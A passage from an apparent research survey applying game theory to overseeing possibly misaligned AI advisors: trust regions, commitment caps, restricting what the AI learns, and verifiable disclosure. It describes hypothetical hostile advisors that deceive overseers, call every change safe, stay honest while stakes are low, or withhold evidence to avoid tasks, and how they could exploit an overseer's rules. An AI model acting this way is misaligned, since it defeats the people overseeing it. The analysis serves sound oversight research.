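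A rule that binds more often can be less extreme. If it binds 90% of the time, its two answers need to differ by only one ninth to offset what the advisor expects from a free overseer. The best such rule responds to "low" with 0.22 and to "high" with 0.33, and the overseer's loss falls to 0.233. As the rule gets closer to always binding, her loss approaches 0.21 but never drops below it. With these payoffs, no degree of commitment makes the advice worth having, even though the messages reveal everything.

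Partial commitment helps only where full commitment could have helped if the advisor had cooperated. In Iakovlev's example of an insurer facing applicants with three levels of risk, the insurer earns 0.21 without communication and 0.27 in the best equilibrium under full commitment. A rule that binds most of the time, combined with a single yes-or-no question, guarantees 0.23. After a change to one of the payoff functions, the guaranteed gain is almost nothing, with the payoff rising only from 0.238 to 0.24. If there are only two states and only one way to make the messages as influential as possible, partial commitment can guarantee the full gain.

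Iakovlev interprets the binding rule as an automated system and the free overseer as a human who takes over some cases. The human may rarely be needed, but the advisor must expect that she might step in, and she must understand its messages well enough to respond correctly.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis excludes equilibria in which the advisor always sends the same message. Iakovlev acknowledges that no rule of this kind can eliminate them, and cites experimental evidence that people avoid such strategies. But in the half-binding example, an advisor that always says "high" gets 1 when the rule binds and 0.3 when it does not (if the free overseer's best guess is again 0.3). Its average is 0.65, compared with 0.5 in the informative equilibrium. Training on approvals could easily produce an AI system that calls every change safe, which is the kind of behavior the analysis excludes.

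### Seeing less instead of promising more

An overseer may find it hard to keep a promise to make decisions she knows are wrong. Sometimes she can get the same benefit by arranging not to see everything the advisor does.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives an example in which a chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. She scores 1 for keeping a viable branch open or closing one that is not viable, and 0 otherwise. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and decides whether to invest in new equipment. He gains 1 from making the investment decision that suits the branch's condition and 2 if the branch stays open. If the officer sees his decision and treats investment as a sign of viability, he will invest even when the branch is failing, to keep it open. She then learns nothing from his decision, so she keeps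 the branch open either way and scores 2/3 on average.

Now suppose an intermediary sees the investment decision and reports to the officer. If the manager invests, the report is "fine". If not, the report is "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 by investing. By not investing, the manager gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so the manager is just willing to be honest. After a "bad" report, the officer knows the branch is failing and closes it. After a "fine" report, the branch is viable with probability 4/5 and she keeps it open. Her score rises to 5/6, although half of the failing branches stay open.

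The overseer never has to act against her own judgment here, because each decision is the best one given what she has seen. Whitmeyer proves that when the overseer has at most two possible decisions and cares about the message only for the information in it, the right kind of blurring does as well as full commitment. She must still commit to reading only the intermediary's report and not the unblurred message. That may be easier to enforce, since she can restrict access to a record more reliably than she can restrict her own later choices.

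Blurring can be a much weaker substitute when there are many possible decisions. Goltsman and colleagues work out the best that a neutral mediator can achieve in LEVEL's setting. The advisor reports to the mediator, who makes a recommendation that the overseer is free to reject. For a bias b of up to 1/2, the overseer's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, and a mediator who adds the right amount of noise achieves this minimum.

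With a bias of 0.1, plain cheap talk allows only two messages, but their formulas give a scheme that uses noise to support three. The mediator learns whether the state is below 0.04, between 0.04 and 0.32, or above 0.32, and normally recommends 0.1, 0.18 or 0.66 accordingly. But about 0.8% of the time, it recommends 0.1 whatever the state. Without this noise, the overseer would respond to the lowest message by choosing 0.02, which is so far below what the advisor wants that the advisor would almost always send the middle message instead. Because the lowest recommendation occasionally comes from a much higher state, the overseer's best response to it is 0.1, so the advisor is willing to send the lowest message.

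The errors in this scheme add up to a loss of 0.030, which matches the formula. The formula is also correct at a bias of 1/8, where the best scheme needs no noise and the loss is 7/192, the same as in the two-interval equilibrium. At a bias of 1/2, it gives 1/12, the loss without advice.

The mediator reduces the overseer's expected loss only slightly compared with cheap talk, from 0.031 to 0.030, while the cap reduces it to 0.0087. The cap does better because it binds the overseer, whereas the mediator can recommend only actions she will want to take. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of conversation with the advisor, using a jointly generated random draw, do as well as the mediator.

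### Several issues at once

An overseer and her advisor may agree on the ideal decision but disagree about which issues matter most. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, study this case under the assumption that the overseer can respond to advice on only some of the issues the decision involves. She may choose which ones, but her decision must be a linear function of the advisor's numbers. They prove that, for almost all combinations of the two parties' priorities, she strictly gains from committing to how she will use the advice.

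In the main example, a CEO sets the budgets of two products on the advice of a division manager who knows the ideal amounts. These amounts are independent and equally variable. Both parties want both budgets to be right, but errors on the first product matter 49 times as much to the CEO as equal errors on the second, while the manager cares most about the total. The CEO can take in only one number. On a scale where perfect advice is worth 100 to the CEO and no advice is worth 0, any equilibrium without commitment is worth 50. The manager can credibly report the ideal total or the ideal difference between the two budgets, but not the ideal budget for the first product, which is what the CEO most wants to know.

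Suppose the CEO commits to using the manager's number only for the first product and leaving the second at its usual level. The manager then reports the first product's ideal budget plus a third of what the second one needs, to make up for some of the shortfall in the total. The advice is distorted, but it now mostly reflects the first product's needs, and is worth about 87 to the CEO.

As with the cap, the CEO gets this advice only by not using it in the way that looks best afterwards. If the manager asks for an extra $1 million for the first product, the CEO's best estimate is that the first product needs $0.9 million and the second $0.3 million. But the CEO has committed to giving the first product the full $1 million and the second nothing extra. If the manager expected the CEO to adjust the budgets instead, the manager would report differently, and the advice would be worth only 50 again.

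## When the overseer does not know whether the advisor is aligned

A cap on the advisor's decisions helps only an overseer who knows roughly which way the advisor leans. If she doesn't, she can plan for the worst case instead. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the advisor is truthful with probability α and otherwise hostile. The overseer knows α and how informative a truthful report would be, but she can't tell from a message which kind of advisor sent it.

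### The trust region

In LEVEL with α = 0.9, an overseer who adopts every number she hears loses 0.058 on average. If she instead treats reports below 0.238 as 0.238 and reports above 0.762 as 0.762, her average loss falls to 0.036, and no other rule does better. She underreacts to truthful reports of extreme states, but a hostile advisor can't push her as far.

The range from 0.238 to 0.762 is her trust region. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one in which the overseer accepts reports inside some trust region as stated and moves all others to its edge.

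The edge is at 0.762 because that is the average state she should expect when a report is above it. Such reports can be truthful or hostile, since a hostile advisor who sees a state below 0.5 does the most harm by getting her to pick the highest number she will accept. Truthful reports above the edge arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.238 = 0.215, and their average state is 0.881. Hostile ones arrive with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and their average state is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.762, so that is her best decision. A report inside the region must be truthful, because a hostile advisor always does more harm with an extreme one.

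LEVEL is equivalent, apart from a constant in the overseer's loss, to a problem that Dworczak and Smolin solve exactly. The trust region extends on either side of 0.5 by

(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / (2α)

if α is at least 1/2. Below that, she should ignore the advisor.

| α | Trust region in LEVEL | Loss with the trust region | Loss if she adopts every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.292 |
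| 0.60 | 0.448 to 0.552 | 0.081 | 0.233 |
| 0.75 | 0.360 to 0.640 | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| 0.90 | 0.238 to 0.762 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.082 to 0.918 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

An overseer who must either adopt every report or ignore them all gains from adopting them only when α is above 6/7, or about 0.86. With the right trust region, she gains whenever α is above 1/2, though the gain is tiny at 0.6. Even at 0.99, the region excludes 8% of the scale at each end, because a hostile advisor always has reason to report states there, while a truthful one rarely does.

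In other problems, the advisor reports a probability for each possible state. The "nearest" point of the region is then the belief that the overseer would lose least by acting on if the report were true. The region need not be symmetric. It extends further towards beliefs where new information changes her decision only a little, because a hostile advisor can do less harm by exploiting her trust there.

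Dworczak and Smolin suggest a use in radiology, where a program estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. Doctors would use intermediate estimates as reported. They would treat an estimate close to 0 or 1 as strong but not conclusive evidence, and would want another test or a second reader before acting as if they were certain.

### Decisions with only two options

In APPROVAL the overseer can only approve or reject, so she can't respond partially. Suppose the advisor knows whether each change is safe. When it is hostile, it recommends every unsafe change and objects to every safe one, so she scores 0 by following it. Following it therefore scores α on average, while rejecting everything scores 0.7. She should follow the advisor on everything if α is above 0.7 and reject every change if α is lower.

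Dworczak and Smolin give a general formula for such decisions. Let G be what the overseer would gain, on average over all proposals, by approving rather than rejecting those that the advisor's information favors. Let L be what she would lose by approving the others. Trust is worthwhile if α exceeds

max(L, G) / (L + G).

In APPROVAL, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7, so the threshold is again 0.7. If the loss from a wrong approval is ten times as large, L rises to 7 and the threshold to 7/7.3, or about 0.96. Calculating from the scores gives the same result. Approving an unsafe change now scores −9, so following a hostile advisor scores 0.7 × (−9) = −6.3. The expected score from following the advisor, α − 6.3(1 − α), is therefore greater than 0.7 only when α is above 7/7.3. The threshold is never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if L and G are the same.

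A less informed advisor needs a higher α. Suppose the advisor knows only the result of a test that passes every safe change and one in seven unsafe changes. Then G is 0.2, L is 0.6 and the threshold for α is 0.75. Compared with this advisor, one that knows everything raises the overseer's score by 0.1 when truthful and lowers it by 0.1 when hostile. She therefore scores higher on average with the fully informed advisor as long as it is more likely to be truthful than hostile.

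The all-or-nothing result also assumes that the overseer has no information of her own. Suppose she can run that test herself with no penalty, and scores 0.9 without the advisor. She could give the advisor a veto, rejecting whatever it calls unsafe and testing whatever it calls safe. She then scores 1 if the advisor is truthful. If it is hostile, she rejects every safe change, but the test still catches six in seven of the unsafe ones, so she scores 0.6. The veto beats testing alone if α is above 0.75, whereas relying on the advisor instead of the test would require an α above 0.9. This is also a trust region, because she treats "certainly safe" as a weaker claim that still gives her reason to test.

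### Why the threshold can be lower with more states

With only two possible states, an advisor is useless if the probability α that it is aligned is 1/2 or less. The overseer can't gain by doing the opposite of what the advisor recommends, because a hostile advisor can sometimes tell the truth. For example, if the states are equally likely and α is 0.3, a hostile advisor can tell the truth two times in seven. The advice is then right half the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5) and carries no information.

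A hostile advisor finds it harder to make its reports uninformative when there are more states. Suppose a software fault has ten equally likely causes, and the advisor knows the real one and names it with probability at least α, whichever it is. For the report "number 7" to carry no information, the advisor must be equally likely to give it whatever the real cause is, so its probability must always be at least α. The same applies to all ten possible reports, so under any one cause their probabilities add up to at least 10α. This total can't exceed 1, so a hostile advisor can make its reports uninformative only if α is at most 1/10. An overseer who has to name the cause is right with probability at least α if she follows the advisor, and 1/10 if she guesses.

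Dworczak and Smolin define the minimal viable alignment as the highest α at which a hostile advisor can make every message worthless. They prove that this threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states. The threshold is exactly 1/K if the advisor has K possible beliefs, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

Even when α is 0.2, twice the threshold of 1/10, the overseer may still name the wrong cause four times in five. If she can only approve or reject, the threshold is at least 1/2, however many states there are. It is also 1/2 in a symmetric case that Dworczak and Smolin work out, where every belief a truthful advisor might report has an exact opposite that a hostile advisor can report instead.

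### Commitment adds nothing against a hostile advisor

An overseer with the right trust region never has to act against her own judgment. In APPROVAL with α = 0.8, the probability that the advisor is truthful and calls a safe change safe is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that it is hostile and calls an unsafe change safe is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. After hearing "safe", she should believe that the change is safe with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so she approves it. With α = 0.6, that probability is only 0.39, so she rejects it. She switches from rejecting to approving at α = 0.7, the same threshold as the best rule fixed in advance.

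Dworczak and Smolin prove this for any problem with finitely many messages and pieces of private information. The overseer and the hostile advisor play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, the overseer can guarantee herself as much by announcing her rule first as she could get by responding to a strategy the advisor has already fixed.

An overseer can use a promise to get better reports from an advisor with a known bias, because both lose when the reports are vague. But a hostile advisor gains whatever the overseer loses, so no promise gives it a reason to help her.

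Dworczak and Smolin still recommend a written protocol over case-by-case judgment. One good reason is that the overseer's judgment is right only if she correctly guesses the hostile advisor's strategy. In LEVEL, she might assume that a hostile advisor always reports 0 or 1. She would then take a report of 0.8 at face value, and a hostile advisor that knew this would report 0.8. A fixed edge at 0.762 protects her without her having to guess how the advisor distributes its false reports.

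### Limiting what the AI is told

The overseer can also limit the harm by choosing what the AI learns. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the overseer should never share her private information with the AI. Fudenberg and Liang make the choice of information the main safeguard. In their model, the AI reports how some attribute of patients relates to their need for treatment. The overseer knows how common the attribute is and how many patients need treatment overall, so the AI's report must agree with both figures.

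In the 40/60 treatment example, the overseer scores 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst. The worst case is so bad because the AI can choose which group she treats. She treats a group if the AI reports that at least half of it needs treatment. She knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and half of the larger group is only 30% of all patients, so she can't rule out a report that most of the larger group needs treatment.

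A rarer attribute removes that choice. If it marks just under 20% of patients, the AI could get the others treated only by claiming that more than 40% of all patients need treatment, which she knows is false. The AI can therefore influence only the marked patients, so she gains or loses about 0.2. If she weights the best case by α and the worst by 1 − α, her average gain is α − 0.6 with the 40/60 attribute and 0.4α − 0.2 with the rarer one. She should therefore provide the 40/60 attribute if α is above 2/3, the rarer one if α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and neither if α is below 1/2.

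This middle option disappears when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. If 25% do, as in the example of an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, each percentage point of patients marked adds 0.01 to both the possible gain and the possible loss. An overseer who cares only about her average score should therefore provide no attribute if α is below 1/2, and one that marks the full 25% if α is above 1/2. The 1% split suits an overseer who has to keep harm below a fixed limit. She also has to know that treatment is rarely needed, because if half of all patients needed it, the AI could get either the 1% or the 99% treated.

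She can do better if she knows something about how predictive an attribute could be. Fudenberg and Liang find that when no more than a third of patients need treatment and α is in an intermediate range, the best attribute could show for certain that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't. Suppose 30% need treatment and α is 1/2. The best attribute marks about 16% of patients, and she knows that at least 16% of the marked group need treatment whatever the AI reports. At best, all the marked patients need it, and she gains 1 for each. At worst, only 16% do, and she loses 0.67 for each patient treated. On average she gains about 0.027 from an AI that is as likely to be hostile as truthful.

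### Following guidance at random

In APPROVAL, following the advisor on a random share of proposals can't do better than both always following it and always ignoring it. Random following works better in a long sequence of decisions where the decision-maker can recover from mistakes.

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that must answer requests one at a time without knowing later ones. With each request, the program receives a suggested answer. Independently each time, the suggestion comes from an adversary with probability β, and otherwise from a guide that knows all future requests and wants to help. The paper's "drop or trust blindly" method builds on an ordinary algorithm. With probability τ, the program adopts the suggestion, as long as the ordinary algorithm could have given the same answer. Otherwise it ignores the suggestion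 and uses the ordinary algorithm's answer.

One application is caching, where a computer must choose which page to drop from its full fast memory when it needs a new one. With room for 1,000 pages, the ordinary algorithm guarantees at most about 15 times as many page loads as perfect foresight would need, plus a fixed number. With a fair coin, the guarantee improves to 4 times if every suggestion is good and 4.4 times if a tenth are bad, but worsens to about 30 times if all are bad. A bad suggestion can set off a chain of further mistakes, but the adversary can't predict the program's coin tosses, and the program's own random choices keep these chains short on average.

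The guarantee holds over every stretch of the sequence, not just the whole, so the program works without being given β or detecting when it changes. But the model assumes that good and bad suggestions come independently, whereas a hostile AI system could save its bad advice for the decisions that matter most. Dallot and colleagues also warn that this approach suits long sequences and that its guarantees for one-off problems are deceptively simple. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) had found the best possible trade-offs between trusted and malicious advice for one such problem, ski rental, where a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them.

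### Where the alignment probability would come from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given. An overseer would have to estimate it, and the right value depends on which decisions she has in mind.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when someone should hand decisions to an agent whose beliefs or values she is unsure of. They prove, under some assumptions about the available options, that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she and the agent are almost perfectly aligned. This means that if she learned the agent's beliefs and values, she would agree with its preferences between any two options. If she disagreed about even one pair, she might face a choice between exactly those two, and the agent would choose wrongly.

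With a single kind of decision, it takes much less to make the overseer better off deciding for herself. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and the overseer receives the contents if she opens it and 0 if she doesn't. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. An agent deciding for her can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box. If it shared her values, it would leave the box closed when only −5 and 3 remained, and she would average 2.33. But this agent values opening the box either 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, with equal probability. In the first case it always opens the box, and in the second it does so only after ruling out −5. She would average 1.92 with the agent, less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself.

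If the agent's values had differed from hers by less than 1 point in either direction, it would have made the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent. But an agent that overvalued opening by 0.9 would open a box it knew contained −0.5, which she would not want. So an estimate of α from one kind of decision may be badly wrong for another.

Even within one kind of decision, the estimate of α may have to be very precise. When wrong approvals are penalized ten times as heavily, following the advisor scores 0.85 if α is 0.98 and 0.49 if it is 0.93, compared with 0.7 for rejecting everything. A record of honest answers may not distinguish these two values, because a hostile advisor could have produced the same record by being honest while little was at stake. Tests that the advisor cannot tell apart from real work would give better evidence. Trust regions can work with a less precise estimate.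 In LEVEL, the region designed for an α of 0.9 still does better than ignoring the advisor if α is actually only 0.73.

### Whether a hostile advisor is too pessimistic a model

Dworczak and Smolin assume hostility as a precaution. How much this assumption changes the overseer's behavior depends on her stakes. The table gives the minimum α at which she should follow a fully informed advisor in APPROVAL, under three assumptions about how the advisor behaves when misaligned.

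| When misaligned, the advisor | α needed if both errors cost the same | α needed if a wrong approval costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| answers at random | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| calls everything safe | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| always gives the wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally harmful, assuming the worst about a misaligned advisor makes the overseer ignore many advisors that would have been useful. When wrong approvals are very harmful, assuming the worst has almost the same effect as assuming that a misaligned advisor simply wants changes approved. Nearly all the harm then comes from unsafe changes that the overseer approves, and both kinds of misaligned advisor recommend every unsafe change.

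*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives some reason to think the worst case is too pessimistic. It divides a model's errors into bias, a tendency to pick the same wrong answer, and variance, a tendency to pick inconsistently. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. An advisor whose errors were mostly random would be closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

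An advisor whose values are almost right can still give the worst possible advice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The AI agrees with them on the first three but values the crash at 1. An overseer who compared the AI's values with her own on randomly chosen settings would find agreement 75% of the time, but the AI's top recommendation would always be the crash.

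Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, an AI that misjudges a single outcome can be catastrophic in this way, however many outcomes there are. With 20 switches, the AI would need to misjudge only one setting in about a million. The theorem shows that such values exist and could pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce them. It also assumes that the AI has unlimited power to get what it wants.

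Advisors with milder aims may not help much either. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that wants the overseer to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible and chooses in advance what information to reveal. The overseer wants to answer correctly. The paper proves that even if the AI breaks ties in her favor, her score is at most 1.5 times what she would get without advice. If the questions are statistically independent, she gains nothing.

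Fudenberg and Liang also treat the AI as either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and leave partial alignment as an open question. For LEVEL, we can at least compare what happens when the overseer prepares for the wrong kind of advisor.

| Rule in LEVEL | Loss if the advisor has a known bias of 0.1 | Loss if it is truthful with probability 0.9 and otherwise hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advisor | 0.083 | 0.083 |
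| Adopt every number | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Cap at 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Trust region from 0.238 to 0.762 | 0.014 | 0.036 |

With these numbers, the overseer loses 0.005 more with the trust region than with the cap if the advisor has only a known bias, provided she sticks to the trust region. She loses 0.015 more with the cap if the advisor might be hostile, because the cap still lets a hostile advisor push her all the way to 0. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the trust region is the better choice.

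## Verifiable disclosure: assuming the worst about what is withheld

The advisors considered so far could send any message in any state. If an advisor can instead prove what it says, the overseer can learn a great deal from it even when it shares none of her goals, provided she draws the right conclusion when it proves nothing.

Suppose an AI advisor proposes changes, and a test harness outside its control grades each one 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The advisor holds a signed report of the grade, which it can show or withhold but cannot forge. The overseer chooses how widely to release the change, on a scale that starts at 0. Her best choice equals the grade, and her loss is the squared distance from it. The advisor always wants a wider release. Without any information, the overseer picks 2.5 and her average loss is 1.25.

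If she responds to silence by picking 2.5, an advisor with a grade of 3 or 4 does better by showing its report. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, so she should pick 1.5. Then an advisor with a 2 also does better by showing its report, so silence can only mean a 1, and she should pick 1. She learns every grade and loses nothing, whereas cheap talk from the same advisor would have given her no information.

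Economists call this argument unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their products, and Milgrom and John Roberts extended it to vague statements in 1986. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) also allows vague statements, as long as they include the truth, so an advisor with a 3 may say "at least 2". The overseer can protect itself by assuming the worst grade each statement allows. Saying "at least 2" then leads to a release of 2, so the advisor would rather say "at least 3".

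The argument works only if reports can't be forged and the advisor can show everything relevant. The overseer must also know that the advisor has a report, that showing it costs nothing and that the advisor wants a wider release.

### The advisor may have nothing to show

In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, the advisor sometimes has no evidence, so an advisor with a bad grade can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no evidence. Suppose the advisor has a report only half the time, and the overseer knows this. An advisor with a 1 or a 2 then stays silent, one with a 3 or a 4 shows its report, and the overseer's best response to silence is 2.17.

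| Probability that the advisor has a report | Best response to silence | Overseer's loss with that response | Her loss if she always treats silence as a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.50 |

Changes without a report deserve a release of 2.5 on average, so an honest advisor with no report always gets less than it deserves. Its penalty is largest when reports are usually available, because most silent advisors are then withholding one. When the probability that a report is available is 0.9, the honest advisor loses more than a full grade.

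The last column shows what happens if the overseer takes "assume the worst" literally. Doing so does little harm when reports almost always exist. When they are missing more than about 36% of the time, she would do better to ignore the advisor and its reports. She therefore needs to know how often evidence exists. An overseer who can require a report for every change has less need to infer what a missing report means.

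Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, conclude that a decision-maker who wants accurate decisions should draw adverse inferences from silence. They discuss this in relation to the right to remain silent, which in the United States bars judges and juries from drawing such inferences. An overseer could promise not to hold silence against advisors, in order to spare the honest ones, but this would make her decisions less accurate. In the half-and-half case above, responding to silence with 2.5 would raise her loss from 0.85 to 0.94.

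### Evidence may be costly, and the advisor's aims unclear

Now suppose the advisor always has a report, but showing it is as bad for the advisor as a reduction of 1.2 in the release. Even if the overseer treats silence as a 1, an advisor with a 2 gets 1 by staying silent and only the equivalent of 0.8 by showing its report. In the best equilibrium, advisors with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the overseer responds to silence with 1.5, and her average loss is 0.125. An advisor with a 2 gets half a grade less than it deserves, while one with a 3 or a 4 gets what it deserves but bears the burden of showing its report.

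To assume the worst, the overseer also has to know which way the advisor is biased. If it is equally likely to want a wider or a narrower release and she can't tell which, no single grade is the worst case, and her best response to silence is 2.5. An advisor that wants a wide release then hides 1s and 2s, and one that wants a narrow release hides 3s and 4s, so she learns the grade only half the time. Responding with 2.5 is fair to an honest advisor that has no report, but it puts much less pressure on the others to disclose.

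Scepticism does harm if the overseer is wrong about the direction of the advisor's bias. Suppose she assumes that the advisor wants a wide release and treats silence as a 1, but it wants a narrow release. It then stays silent about every change, and her average loss is 3.5, almost three times what she would lose by deciding alone. An AI system that wanted to avoid being assigned a task could similarly exploit a sceptical overseer by withholding proof that it could do the task well.

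### True evidence can come from a large pool

An advisor with many pieces of evidence can mislead by choosing which ones to show. In APPROVAL, a pass on the test that catches six in seven unsafe changes raises the overseer's belief that a change is safe to 0.75. But a single pass is weaker evidence if the advisor can run several such tests independently and choose which result to show her. Her belief should be 0.62 if the advisor ran two tests, 0.54 if it ran three and 0.48 if it ran four, and with four she should reject the change. If an honest advisor ran only one test and got a pass but can't prove how many it ran, she should discount that pass in the same way.

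The overseer may not even know how many tests the advisor ran. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a buyer starts out 50% sure that a product is good and wants to be 75% sure before adopting it. The seller privately runs some number of tests and shows one result. If the seller can run two tests on average, a favorable result has to be strong enough to justify 83% confidence on its own. If the average is ten, it has to justify 95%.

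The overseer has other possible responses besides raising the standard. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes an example with five independent facts, each equally likely to support the advisor's request or not. The overseer wants to accept if at least three support it, but the advisor can show her only two. If she accepts whenever he shows her any two supporting facts, she wrongly accepts in the ten cases out of 32 where exactly two facts support the request.

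Suppose she instead numbers the facts in advance and accepts only if the advisor shows her two neighboring facts that support the request, such as the second and third. She now makes a mistake in only five cases. In four of them, exactly two neighboring facts support the request, so she wrongly accepts. In the other, only facts one, three and five support it, so she wrongly rejects because the advisor has no neighboring pair to show. She can do slightly better by putting the first three facts in one group and the last two in another, and requiring both supporting facts to come from the same group. Any three facts must include two from the same group, so she never rejects a good request, and she wrongly accepts in only four cases. The grouping helps because it limits the advisor's choice of what to show, even though it has nothing to do with the content of the facts.

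A higher standard usually does some harm to honest advisors. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a speaker wants to show that their average performance on two tasks was above the population average, but can present only one result. The results are independent percentile ranks. If the listener accepts any speaker who presents a result above the 50th percentile, the listener is wrong a quarter of the time. The best rule requires a result above roughly the 67th percentile, which reduces the error rate to a sixth. One third of the remaining errors are rejections of speakers who deserved acceptance, such as one at the 60th percentile on both tasks.

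### People trust silence too much

Unraveling also requires the overseer to be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the more accurate their guesses were, and senders earned more the higher those guesses were.

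Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, although in theory they should have disclosed every number above 1. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so withholding unfavorable numbers was a sensible response.

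In the four-grade example, an overseer who responds to silence with 2.1 instead of 1 lets the advisor hide 2s as well as 1s, which raises her average loss from 0 to about 0.3. Overseers of AI systems may be worse off than the receivers who got feedback, because they might never find out what a silent advisor was hiding. A written rule for responding to silence would be useful to them, even if a perfectly rational overseer would not need one.

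### Why a promise often adds nothing

A series of theorems shows that, under fairly broad conditions, a perfectly rational overseer cannot improve on scepticism by promising to reward candor, for example by promising not to penalize an advisor that volunteers bad results. Under these conditions, no promise does better than the best equilibrium without one.

Hart and colleagues explain why with the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter can prove they are worth only 30. Without commitment, those with bad evidence stay silent, and the dean pays 50 to anyone who shows nothing. To make them reveal their evidence, the dean would have to promise to pay at least as much for bad evidence as for silence. But these professors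 are worth less than the ones with no evidence, so paying them more would move salaries further from what the professors are worth, and paying them the same would make no use of the evidence.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) make the argument more generally in *Mechanisms with Evidence*. In any group of advisors that the overseer can't tell apart in equilibrium, those that deserve better than the group's average would prove it if they could. If they don't, they must lack the evidence, and no promise from the overseer can supply it. Those that deserve worse may have evidence but will show it only for a reward, which would defeat the overseer's purpose of using the evidence to give them less.

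The theorems differ in what they assume:

- In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the advisor always wants acceptance, the overseer can only accept or reject, and she can check at most one of two relevant facts.
- In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, the decision is the same, but the advisor chooses which true statement to make. The best rule needs no randomness, and the overseer never has to act against her own judgment to follow it.
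- Itai Sher's 2011 theorem allows more than two decisions, as long as the overseer's payoff is suitably concave relative to the advisor's.
- Hart and colleagues assume that every advisor wants the decision to be as high as possible and that, whatever the overseer believes, her payoff falls steadily on either side of one best decision. The advisor can always show all its evidence, and can imitate any advisor with less. It also leans slightly towards the whole truth when it has nothing to gain by withholding.
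- Ben-Porath and colleagues allow several advisors with independent information, each able to show everything it has. Some may want a higher decision and others a lower one, without the overseer knowing which, so a promise would not help in the example above where she did not know the advisor's aims.

These are good reasons not to put much effort into making a promise credible when the advisor simply wants approval and can show its evidence freely. But they assume that the best equilibrium would arise without the promise, and there may be worse ones. Suppose the overseer can only approve or reject a change, and approving it is worth its grade minus 2.5. If she sees every grade, she approves the 3s and 4s and gains 0.5 per proposal on average. But as Titova and Zhang note, with only two decisions, advisors with high quality may not mind being confused with slightly worse ones. If the advisor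 says "at least 2" whenever that is true, the average grade behind the statement is 3, so she approves, and her average gain falls to 0.375. Advisors with a 3 or a 4 have no reason to be more precise. If she announces beforehand that she will approve only on proof of a 3 or better, her average gain returns to 0.5. She would be willing to follow that rule without a binding promise, but announcing it lets the advisor know which equilibrium to expect.

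### When a promise does better than scepticism

When showing evidence lowers the advisor's payoff, an overseer who commits to a response can do better than in any equilibrium without commitment. In the earlier case where showing a report lowers the advisor's payoff by 1.2, an overseer without a commitment can't respond to silence with less than 1, because even the worst change deserves 1. If she commits to a response of 0.75, an advisor whose change deserves 2 does better by showing its report. Only advisors whose changes deserve 1 stay silent, and her average loss drops from 0.125 to about 0.016. She has to keep this commitment even though she knows that a silent advisor's change deserves a slightly wider release. The advisor also bears the loss from showing reports more often, and in practice the overseer may have to provide the computing time.

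A promise can also help if the advisor doesn't always want more. Hart and colleagues change their example so that half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have evidence that they are worth 30. This second group wants a salary of 50, because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean learns nothing, pays everyone 45 and is wrong by 15 each time. If the dean commits to paying 30 to professors who show this evidence and 70 to those who stay silent, the second group is willing to reveal its evidence, since both salaries are 20 away from what it wants. The dean then pays the second group exactly what it is worth and overpays the first by 10. Like the cap in LEVEL, the promise works because different advisors want different decisions.

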